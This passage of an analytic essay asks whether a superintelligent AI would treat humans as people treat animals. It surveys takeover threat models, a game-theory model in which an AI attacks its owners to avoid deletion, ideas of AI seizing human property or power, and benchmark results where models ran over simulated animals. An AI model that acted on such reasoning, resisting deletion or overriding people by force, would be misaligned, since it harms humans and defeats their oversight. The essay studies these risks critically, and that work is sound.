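Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has made similar remarks. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he said in September 2026 that AI systems currently prioritize achieving whatever goal people give them over human well-being. In November he told Kennedy, in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), that a superintelligent AI could easily get rid of humans if it saw them as an obstacle. That is closer to how farmers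 treated wolves than to how they treat gorillas.

Hinton's best-known comparison suggests that AI might use humans as a resource. Time (2023) quoted him as saying that AI would get smarter than humans and take over, and that anyone who wanted to know how that feels should "ask a chicken". He didn't say that AI would farm people, but Rise for Animals, which campaigns against animal experiments, imagines an AI breeding, using and slaughtering humans.

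The idea that AI might care for humans well but deny them freedom is the oldest of the three. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying that once computers got control, humans would "survive at their sufferance" and, with luck, the computers might keep them as pets.

Farming humans is the least likely of these outcomes. People farm chickens because they want meat and eggs and have no cheaper way to get them. A highly capable AI would probably have little use for human bodies, and machines could do most human work better. It might need human workers at first, or want people to study, as scientists want mice. If it did use humans as a resource, it might well become indifferent to them once it no longer needed them. American farmers stopped needing most of their horses and mules when they bought tractors, and the number on farms fell from about 25 million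 in 1920 to only about three million by 1960.

### Would a kind AI still be a master?

Many researchers hope to avoid the bad outcomes by building an AI that cares about people. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even if they succeeded, the AI would be humanity's master. He uses the political theorist Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. A kind dictator therefore dominates citizens even without ever interfering, because their freedom lasts only as long as the dictator's goodwill. Citizens of a working democracy can contest their taxes and remove the government, so taxing them isn't domination.

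Sparrow concludes that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He isn't satisfied by the reply that a friendly AI could ask people what they want and then do it, because people couldn't stop the AI if they disagreed and it went ahead anyway. He admits that an AI designed never to want to act against human interests is a hard case for the theory. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he worries that the AI's fixed idea of human interests might be wrong. He thinks concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that could lead to superintelligent AI.

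In Britain, the Animal Welfare Act 2006 moves some of the power over a dog from its owner to Parliament and the courts, but gives none to the dog. An owner who neglects the dog's needs can be prosecuted. In this respect, the dog is better off than humans would be under a single dominant AI, because people more powerful than its owner can step in. But the dog had no say in the Act and can't object if Parliament repeals it, and the owner may still have it put down even if it is healthy.

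Care without freedom would probably be worse for humans than it is for cats. Humans can form and revise a plan for their lives, and Alasdair Cochrane's defence of owning animals depends on the claim that most animals can't. How much worse would depend on how often the AI interfered. People who hardly noticed the interference might live much as they do now, and someone with a fatal disease might gladly accept an AI master that could cure it. Sparrow allows that people should perhaps accept such a bargain in some circumstances, but wants them to recognise what they would be giving up.

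In August 2025, Hinton proposed a different model: developers should give AI "maternal instincts", he said, because a mother controlled by her baby is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He argued that most such AIs wouldn't want to lose the instinct, because they wouldn't want humans to die.

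This is a counterexample to the fourth step of the argument, since mothers don't treat babies as farmers treat hens. But "controlled" is too strong. A baby can get fed by crying, but it can't stop its mother from moving to another country. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, objected that developers are very far from being able to hit this target precisely, and that success would still mean a degree of subjugation and "quite literal infantilisation". Unlike babies, who grow up, humans might also never leave the AI's control.

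### Animals did not design humans

Probably the most important difference between the two cases is that people have some influence over an AI's values, whereas gorillas had none over human values. People choose an AI's training data, reward some of its behaviour, test it and can still retrain it. They also train it largely on human writing, so it learns human concepts, including moral ones.

The usual reply is that developers don't write an AI's goals line by line. They adjust a neural network until it does well in training, but often can't predict how it will behave in very different situations. Similarly, natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, yet humans invented contraception. Unlike natural selection, developers can watch for such surprises and correct them, but only while they still control the AI.

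The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer accepts that the comparison with animals fails here, because humans create AI and ants did not create humans. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he therefore supposes that ants had somehow made humans serve them, and asks what success would have looked like. He tells the story through short memoirs by the humans.

- In one, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study anything else, so when a disease kills the colonies they have no idea what to do.
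- In another, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. They breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the ants in order to kill them. The ants couldn't have forbidden this, because they can't understand what an anteater farm is.
- Elsewhere, humans may only give the ants information. They can tell ants where food is, but they can't explain infection, and a fungus wipes the ants out.
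- In the last memoir, a council of humans interprets what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides to send some of them through space at close to the speed of light.

Conitzer's worry, unlike Soares's, is that even an AI that faithfully served humans might have options they couldn't imagine, so they couldn't tell it in advance which ones to avoid. The council's ants have devoted servants but don't understand what is happening to them. Humans could therefore succeed in designing a helpful AI and still end up cared for but not free.

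Humans are much better placed than ants because they can already talk to AI systems and follow many of their explanations. This might be enough if AI is only somewhat more intelligent than people. Conitzer doubts that anyone can be confident that humans could understand everything important, and points out that quantum physics already strains human understanding. Conitzer also accepts that a less extreme AI, superior to humans only in speed or engineering, could still be extremely dangerous. Research on controlling that kind of AI may be useful even if it would fail for an AI as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above ants.

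### People help some animals they don't need

Some people pay for elephant sanctuaries, which shows that humans don't always treat weaker beings as tools or obstacles. Conservation has also helped some of the gorillas in Russell's comparison. Mountain gorillas in the Virunga mountains of central Africa numbered about 250 in 1981 and just over 600 in 2016, thanks largely to rangers and vets, though tourists' money helped pay for their work.

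One reply is that efforts to protect animals are tiny compared with the harm people do to farmed animals. These efforts are also selective, favoring widely admired animals such as gorillas over broiler chickens.

A little concern from an AI might help humans more than a little concern from people helps chickens. Giving every farmed chicken a good life would make meat much more expensive. An AI that controlled enormous resources might keep all of humanity comfortable with a tiny share of them, so it wouldn't have to care very much. This is a reasonable basis for hope if the AI cares about people at all.

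An AI that cared about humans might still not care about what they want. People who love pugs have bred them with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe. An AI could similarly be fond of some feature of humans, and change or preserve people to suit its own taste.

### Intelligence does not settle what an AI wants

People of similar intelligence treat animals very differently. Indians, for example, eat far less meat than Chinese people. This weakens the fourth step of the argument, which treats human conduct as a result of superior intelligence. People use and care for animals partly because they evolved to enjoy meat and to feel protective towards small, helpless creatures. An AI need not have either tendency.

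In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If this is right, greater intelligence would not make an AI kinder to humans or more inclined to exploit them.

In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) also assumes no link between intelligence and morality. The paper lists eight moral principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold and gives a subjective confidence level for each. Van Belle has low confidence that more conscious beings are more moral, partly because power corrupts. He has high confidence in a "gradualist" principle, under which an AI would put its own needs above those of less sentient humans. But he has equally high confidence in "recurprocity", under which an AI would treat weaker beings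 well in the hope that its own successors would do the same for it. These two principles conflict, and Van Belle says that no empirical evidence supports the list.

Some philosophers think there are moral facts that a superintelligent AI could discover for itself. Conitzer considers this possible and finds it somewhat reassuring, but adds that the facts might not favour humans. The right thing to do might be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

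The prediction that AI would be indifferent to humans withstands these objections better than the other predictions do. An AI with almost any goal would have some reason to keep running and to gain resources. According to Rogelberg, Hinton expects any capable AI that acts on its own to develop these two subgoals. Such an AI could harm people without a human appetite for meat or power if its goal left them out and it had a use for the land and energy they depend on. But this reasoning would be just as strong if humans had always treated gorillas well, so the treatment of gorillas only illustrates the danger, and evidence for it has to come from AI.

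### Would AI copy how people treat animals?

Campaigners sometimes argue that AI could learn to mistreat humans from what humans write about animals. Rise for Animals argues that developers train AI on writing full of human discrimination against other species, so the AI will learn that superior intelligence entitles one to use others. An AI more intelligent than humans could then apply that rule to them. The group adds that AI already runs some factory farms. It quotes Sam Tucker of Open Paws, who works on AI and animals and thinks an AI trained to think this way would probably not treat people well.

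AI systems plausibly pick up human attitudes. But people don't consistently follow the rule that intelligence gives a right to use others. They don't farm babies or adults with severe cognitive disabilities, and most would be horrified by the idea. In their writing, people far more consistently express the view that humans matter most. An AI that copied this view would put humans above both animals and machines. Human writing also contains arguments for animal rights and much praise for people who protect the weak. The way people treat animals is consistent with both "the clever may use the less clever" and "humans come first", and which of these an AI learned would depend on how it generalised.

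A sharper objection is that treating animals better may not affect how an AI treats humans. If developers can make an AI care about suffering, they can presumably make it care about humans directly, whether or not people keep eating chickens. If they can't control what it cares about, it isn't clear why better treatment of animals would change its values. An AI that chose to judge humans by their conduct could just as well look at how they treat machines, or beings that can do mathematics.

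This objection defeats the strong claim that people must stop using animals to be safe from AI. It does not defeat the weaker claim that, if developers have only partial control over an AI's values, broad concern for anyone who can suffer might be easier to instil, or last longer, than a special exception for one species. An AI with only the special exception might also interpret "human" too narrowly. But broad concern is also risky for humans, because an AI that gave serious weight to chickens' suffering would have a strong reason to stop people from farming them, by force if necessary. Doing so might be good for the world, but many people would not consider the AI obedient.

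Recurprocity faces a similar objection. If an AI can shape its successors, it can make them care about it directly, without first being kind to humans. If it can't, its kindness to humans might not influence them.

*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes judging an AI by how it treats weaker agents. Its "Shepherd Test" assesses four kinds of behaviour modelled on how humans relate to animals: care, control, use for the stronger party's ends, and moral reflection. In one example, a household robot shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a faulty toy robot and a simulated pet. The household robot's rewards depend only on how well the household runs, so researchers can see whether it helps the others, manages them or lets them break down.

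Watching how an AI treats weaker agents before it has power over people is sensible, but the proposed pass mark is odd. To pass, an AI must score well above half on using weaker agents, controlling them and preserving itself, while its care for them need only fall within a limited range. An AI that treated humans as a farmer treats sheep might pass. Bouneffouf and colleagues also expect a passing AI to recognise the risks of "domesticating" humans and avoid them, but the formula doesn't require this. Their proposal is conceptual, and they don't report testing any AI.

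### What tests of language models have found

Researchers have measured how language models weigh animals' interests. In an early attempt, *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI*, Ghose, Tse and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score answers from itself and Claude 2.1. The models' answers showed more consideration for some animals than for others, much as people's do.

*Speciesism in AI* (2025) gave 17 models statements that discriminate against animals. On average the models recognised the statements as speciesist 86% of the time, but even the model that condemned the most judged only 53% of them morally wrong. Overall, the models condemned using animals for meat least often (28%) and using them for fur most often (49%). Newer models weren't consistently better at recognising speciesist statements or more critical of them.

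A model can use the vocabulary of animal ethics without favouring animal welfare. ANIMA, a benchmark described in *Assert, don't describe* (2026), is designed to distinguish the two by pairing an answer that favours animal welfare with one that acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion. Both answers use much the same words.

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten AI models would avoid options that harm animals when booking outings for enthusiastic customers who didn't mention animals. In one of the 13 scenarios, a customer in Seville wants an authentic local spectacle, and the model can book a bullfight, a flamenco show or a cathedral tour. Varying the prices, ratings and order of the options gave 156 bookings per model. Choosing at random would have avoided harm to animals 65% of the time. The best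 model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the two worst, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, about 19%.

These low scores don't prove the models were indifferent to animals, because the researchers deliberately made the harmful outing the closest match to the request. A model that simply tried to please the customer would do badly. When the instructions described the travel company as favouring what is good for people, animals and places, scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%.

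The same study offers some support for the claim that models copy human attitudes. The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but avoided camel rides in Morocco only 2% of the time. They generally did better on activities whose effects on animals get more public attention. The evidence is weak because the study had only 13 scenarios, but it suggests that the models had learned which uses of animals people argue about rather than a general rule about suffering.

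*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models will use extra fuel to avoid running over animals. Nine models each harvested corn on a simulated farm with two tractors. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took two units. Each tractor began with more than enough fuel to finish the harvest without hitting anything. Each model played 30 shifts with instructions that listed "your morality" among the things the team would be scored on, and 30 with instructions that omitted it.

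When the instructions included morality, the share of encounters in which the model drove over the animal ranged from 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 98.8% for GPT-4o mini. One GPT-4o mini output read, "Heading over the pig, delivering crops!" The models almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they could use the controls. Terra also had the best harvest, so avoiding the animals did not reduce it much.

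When the prompt did not mention morality, all six of the models that reason before answering drove over animals more than 84% of the time. Keeping the moral instruction but adding four points about how the tractor worked raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4% to 39%. Adding unrelated text of the same length made no difference.

Every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. The researchers suspect that the models were protecting the farmer's assets more than the animals themselves. If so, being property helped protect farm animals in this game. The models' written answers had shown roughly the reverse pattern, justifying harm to farmed animals more readily than harm to others.

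These results make the indifference prediction a little more concrete. Many current models, given a simple goal, will ignore harm that nobody has told them to avoid, even when avoiding it is easy. But the animals were imaginary, and no test had a human in the tractor's path. A model that drives over a boar might well stop for a child, since developers train models much harder to protect people than wildlife.

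The tests reveal even less about an AI that had taken control. In every case, a person had given the model a job, and a few sentences from that person could change its behaviour completely. A dominant AI would not depend on such instructions, and no developer could retrain it if it behaved badly. Hume argued that humans have little to fear from animals, which can't resist them, and no current model has that kind of power over humans. The models' behaviour also varied between the two tests. Of the four models in both, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the kindest to animals when acting as a travel agent but the most dangerous when driving a tractor.

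## Would a legal order kept by AI systems protect humans?

The law might protect humans even from AI systems that don't care about them, if those systems had their own reasons to uphold it. A shopkeeper's goods are fairly safe even from customers who dislike her, because most of them also own things and want the police to catch thieves. If AI systems came to run most of the economy, they would probably want property and contract law among themselves, and some writers expect that law to cover human owners too. The main objection is that humans have kept such law for thousands of years without giving animals rights under it.

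### Law without shared values

The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, asked readers to imagine choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell. They need cheap goods and neighbours who won't rob or kill them, but they don't need those neighbours to share their values. Hanson thought humans would be in much the same position once robots became vastly more capable. If the robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, he expected humans' savings to buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

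Humans may eventually have little to rely on except the legal order. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, expects AI to outcompete humans economically. Today's laws, contracts and property rights would then have to survive for human shareholders to keep their wealth and for governments to tax AI to pay people an income.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi explains why AI systems might respect human property even when they could easily take it. If taking from weak owners becomes normal, every owner has to fear being next. An AI would have good reason to fear this, since newer models may soon overtake it. Assadi wants AI systems to have property rights so that they come to depend on the same system as humans. In a 2026 podcast interview (AXRP, episode 48), Assadi argued that they wouldn't then kill or rob humans, because doing so would undermine something extremely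 valuable to them.

### The farmer and the hen

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that nobody considers a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hens. Likewise, AI systems could without contradiction respect each other's property while taking whatever humans owned.

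Animal law supports doubts that a legal order kept by AI systems would protect humans. The ruling in *Pierson v. Post* kept the peace between hunters. The fox had no claim to its life, and this did not make either man's own property less secure.

The disagreement is about what an AI would conclude from seeing another AI rob a human. It would have to worry about newer models if it concluded that the strong may rob the weak, but it would have nothing to fear if it concluded only that AIs may rob humans. Humans have mostly drawn the line with animals by species rather than strength, so a frail old farmer doesn't worry that people will treat him like a hen, because everyone can tell humans from hens.

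That line would be harder to draw if humans and AI systems owned things together. An AI that had lent money to a million people, or held shares in the same companies as they did, would lose money if those people were ruined. Assadi's argument is therefore stronger for a thoroughly mixed economy than for one where AI systems deal mainly with each other.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI systems would need anything like human law. One AI might dominate all the others, or several might inspect each other's minds to check for honesty or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted. Humans couldn't join in, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. This is speculative, since nobody can yet reliably read an AI's intentions from its internal workings. But AI systems that could do this would have much less need to judge each other by how they treated humans.

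### Humans can talk

Hanson's post partly answers the example of the hen. It mentions that wild animals don't obey laws or keep the peace, and that people find it hard to form productive relations with them. Humans can do all of this, but a sheepdog is still property even though it can too, up to a point, since it works hard and rarely bites anyone.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, thinks people don't trade with animals mainly because animals can't negotiate. A common argument holds that AI systems wouldn't trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. Grace replies that ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning pipes, chasing pests off crops, or leaving a kitchen before someone poisons them. A million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day. Grace roughly estimates that they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, less than a human cleaner would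 charge.

People can't get most of these services from ants by force, and they don't buy them because they can't tell ants what they want or hold them to a bargain. An AI could tell humans what it wanted. Grace concedes that the comparison is also worrying, because ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI may eventually be able to do everything humans can.

In *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, Matthew Barnett (2025) argues that relations between human groups of unequal power are a better guide to human-AI relations than human-animal relations are, because AI systems can already express themselves well and he expects future ones to negotiate, plan and use the courts. Large countries often trade with small ones instead of invading them, and large companies hire low-paid workers instead of enslaving them. Barnett is arguing for AI rights, but the argument also applies to protecting humans,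 since a contract between an AI and a human gives rights to both.

A commenter on Barnett's post objected that slaveholders in North America could talk to the people they enslaved and make agreements with them. Newborns can't make agreements, yet they have rights. So the ability to communicate is neither sufficient nor necessary for legal protection.

The objection is sound. Being able to talk makes trade possible, but the stronger party still needs a reason to prefer trade to force. Dogs are another example. People communicate with dogs well enough to train them, but they bred wolves into animals that are eager to please instead of bargaining with them. An AI that could reshape humans, or replace them with machines, might not need to bargain either.

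### Why both sides would attack

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have tried to work out when trade would be the better choice. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they consider an AI that is roughly as capable as humans and has goals its makers didn't intend. Under current law it is a company's property, much as a cow is a farmer's. The owner may retrain or delete it, and the police and courts would side with the owner.

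In the model, each side can either attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The numbers measure how much each side gets of what it wants.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true of humans. So both attack and each gets 1,000, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

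Only the order of the figures matters, and it reflects the assumptions that war destroys resources and that whoever strikes an unprepared opponent gains a great deal. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't change the result, because it already expects humans to delete it.

### A cruelty law for AI

In an earlier draft of the article, Salib and Goldstein predicted that AI systems would become little safer if people gave them basic protections. They compared these protections to the right against needless harm that people have granted to some animals.

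Suppose the law forbids the owner to delete the AI but still lets the owner decide what it works on. Humans can exploit the AI, and it can obey them or attack. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an obedient AI gets a payoff of 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get from a war. Humans get 3,500 from exploiting it, more than the 3,000 they would get from leaving it alone. The two sides therefore stay at peace, but the AI is not free, which is roughly the position of farm animals under a cruelty statute.

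This peace is fragile for two reasons. The first is that the two sides need more than 4,000 to share. The AI will obey only if it gets more than 1,000, and humans would do better to leave it alone unless they keep more than 3,000. If a surprise attack yielded only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right could satisfy both sides, and they would return to war.

The other reason is that the AI would have little cause to believe the promise. Humans give something up whenever they respect the right, so they would be tempted to drop it later. Salib and Goldstein cite factory farming as evidence of how reluctant people are to grant such rights out of kindness.

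### How trade could change the result

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the private-law rights that companies have to make contracts, own property and sue over harm. A treaty in which humans and AI systems promised not to destroy each other wouldn't work, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as trading a vaccine design for computing time.

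In the model, each side gains 3 from every deal that both honour. A surprise attack gains 5,000 but ends the game, while the two sides can keep trading, and after 1,667 deals each has 5,001. Each side therefore does better by leaving the other alone if it can count on enough future trade. The other two rights support the first. Without property rights, the owner could confiscate whatever the AI earned, and without the right to sue, people could threaten to damage the AI unless it accepted their terms.

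So the proposal protects humans by ending AI's status as property. The underlying idea, as Salib put it in AXRP's episode 44 (2025), is that how AI systems treat humans will depend to a significant extent on how humans treat them. In the model, the AI's choice depends only on whether it gains more from peace than from war, not on how people treat anyone else. This differs from the campaigners' claim that AI might learn cruelty from factory farms.

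The proposal would also let the law penalize an AI by taking its money or contracts, which is impossible if the AI owns nothing. Salib and Goldstein would use that threat to enforce duties, such as a ban on AI systems improving their own abilities without human oversight. They would also refuse AI systems a general right to privacy or to copy themselves.

### What has to be true for the proposal to work

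**The future has to matter enough to the AI.** Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than immediate ones, and write that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. With these numbers, that holds only if the discount is below 0.06% per deal. If each deal is worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total (3 divided by 0.001), less than the 5,000 from an attack. The same calculation applies if there is a small chance after each deal that trade will end, for instance because a new government repeals the AI's rights.

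**Trade prevents war only if each side expects the other to keep the peace.** An AI that expects humans to attack still gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so fear alone could start a war that both sides would regret. Granting the rights openly might help by showing the AI that humans intend to trade.

**War has to be costly for the AI.** Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect to end up with 40%, so both do better under any settlement that gives each of them more than that. An AI that was certain to win without destroying anything could expect to get everything, so it would have no reason to settle. Salib and Goldstein write that "we are dead either way" if the first candidates for rights are that powerful.

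Rights therefore make a difference only for AI systems that humans can't safely control but that can't easily defeat humans either. An AI in that range might use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer needs peace with humans. Besides the ban on unsupervised self-improvement, Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could keep a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. They admit that these ideas are only sketches.

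The model treats all AI systems as a single player, so it doesn't rely on their fear of each other, and the example of the hen doesn't refute it. But it does require humans to keep having something useful to sell, which Hanson's retirees don't need.

### If human work loses its value

Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable even after AI is better at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty needs an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her. Similarly, an AI that never had enough computer chips might pay humans to look after its servers and save the chips for work it valued more.

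This works only if the AI is short of something that humans don't need. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that if energy were the scarce resource, the AI would do the work itself and have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Comparative advantage also reveals little about wages. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes that both sides gain from trade, but that the theory doesn't determine how they share the gains. If a machine could do a person's daily work for $2, no AI would pay the person more than that, and someone who needs $10 a day for food and shelter couldn't live on it. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* argues that AI won't replace humans as completely as machines replaced horses, because humans and AI are too different. But it agrees that having work doesn't guarantee having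 enough to eat.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes a more basic objection, that nobody has to pay for labor or property they can take by force. The theory of comparative advantage describes trade between parties who have already agreed not to take either that way. Salib and Goldstein answer that using force brings heavy losses, but this is true only while humans can still do a lot of damage.

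Humans who lost their jobs to AI could live on what they owned, unlike horses replaced by tractors, which owned nothing. In the long run, human safety would therefore depend less on trade than on whether AI systems respected human property.

### Humans would start as owners

Humans have a large advantage over animals because they already own nearly everything, including the AI systems, and write the law. Farmers could take a hen's eggs without cancelling any title, because no law had ever given her one. To take human property, AI systems would have to cancel existing titles, and some of their own titles would depend on those. For instance, an AI that had bought a data centre from a human company would own it only because the company had owned it first.

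Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this head start would last. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions by running across a board marked with options. Nobody can say how or when the arrangement would end, but humans would surely soon be in charge. The example is a little unfair because mice can't notice that someone is cheating them, while humans could for as long as they understood what the AI systems were doing.

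People have sometimes kept their property after losing power. England's landed families had lost most of their political influence by the early twentieth century, yet the writer Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30% of the land. Russia's landowners lost their estates within months of the 1917 revolution. One difference is that most of those who gained power in England wanted secure property themselves, while the Bolsheviks aimed to abolish private land ownership. This fits Hanson's argument that the weak are safe if the strong depend on the same law.

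Other cases fit it badly. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States, a written constitution and a newspaper. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia gave the land to white settlers by lottery anyway, and in 1838 soldiers drove the Cherokee out. Thousands of them died. The settlers' property remained secure because everyone understood that the state was taking land from Native Americans and not from white farmers.

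American courts also protected settlers' titles without protecting Native American owners. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that only the government could acquire land from Native American nations, and refused to recognise titles that private buyers had bought directly from them. AI systems could similarly declare their own titles valid, regardless of who sold them the property, and stop recognising anyone else's.

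Usefulness doesn't always protect owners either. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of rich merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants couldn't recover loans from people the Inquisition had imprisoned, so they became reluctant to deal with Portuguese traders in general. Assadi's argument predicts this kind of damage, but it didn't stop the Inquisition.

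### Who decides who counts as a person?

In *From Slaves to Synths?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) suggests that people, who now ask whether the law should recognise AI systems as legal persons, may one day have to ask whether AI systems will recognise humans. He takes some comfort from history, in which the circle of legal persons has widened slowly but "rarely shrinks".

The past extension of legal rights to more people is weaker evidence than it seems that AI systems would protect humans. Women and formerly enslaved people won recognition through long struggles, from other humans who depended on them in many ways and had reason to fear unrest. States have also taken rights away. Nazi Germany stripped its Jewish citizens of their political rights in 1935, then took most of their property, and then murdered those it could reach.

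Chesterman distinguishes two reasons for making something a legal person. The law treats companies as persons because doing so is useful, and humans as persons because they matter in themselves. An AI-run legal system could recognise humans for either reason. The first reason might disappear if human work and cooperation lost their value, and the second would depend on what the AI systems cared about.

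Unlike Salib and Goldstein, Chesterman thinks no state should make AI a legal person yet, partly because companies could shift the blame for harm onto an AI with no money to pay damages. That objection is weaker if the AI owns property it can lose. Chesterman also lists the option of reserving legal personality for humans and their institutions. Idaho's and Utah's bans on legal personhood, which cover AI as well as animals, would probably block Salib and Goldstein's proposal there, but they couldn't make AI judges treat humans as persons.
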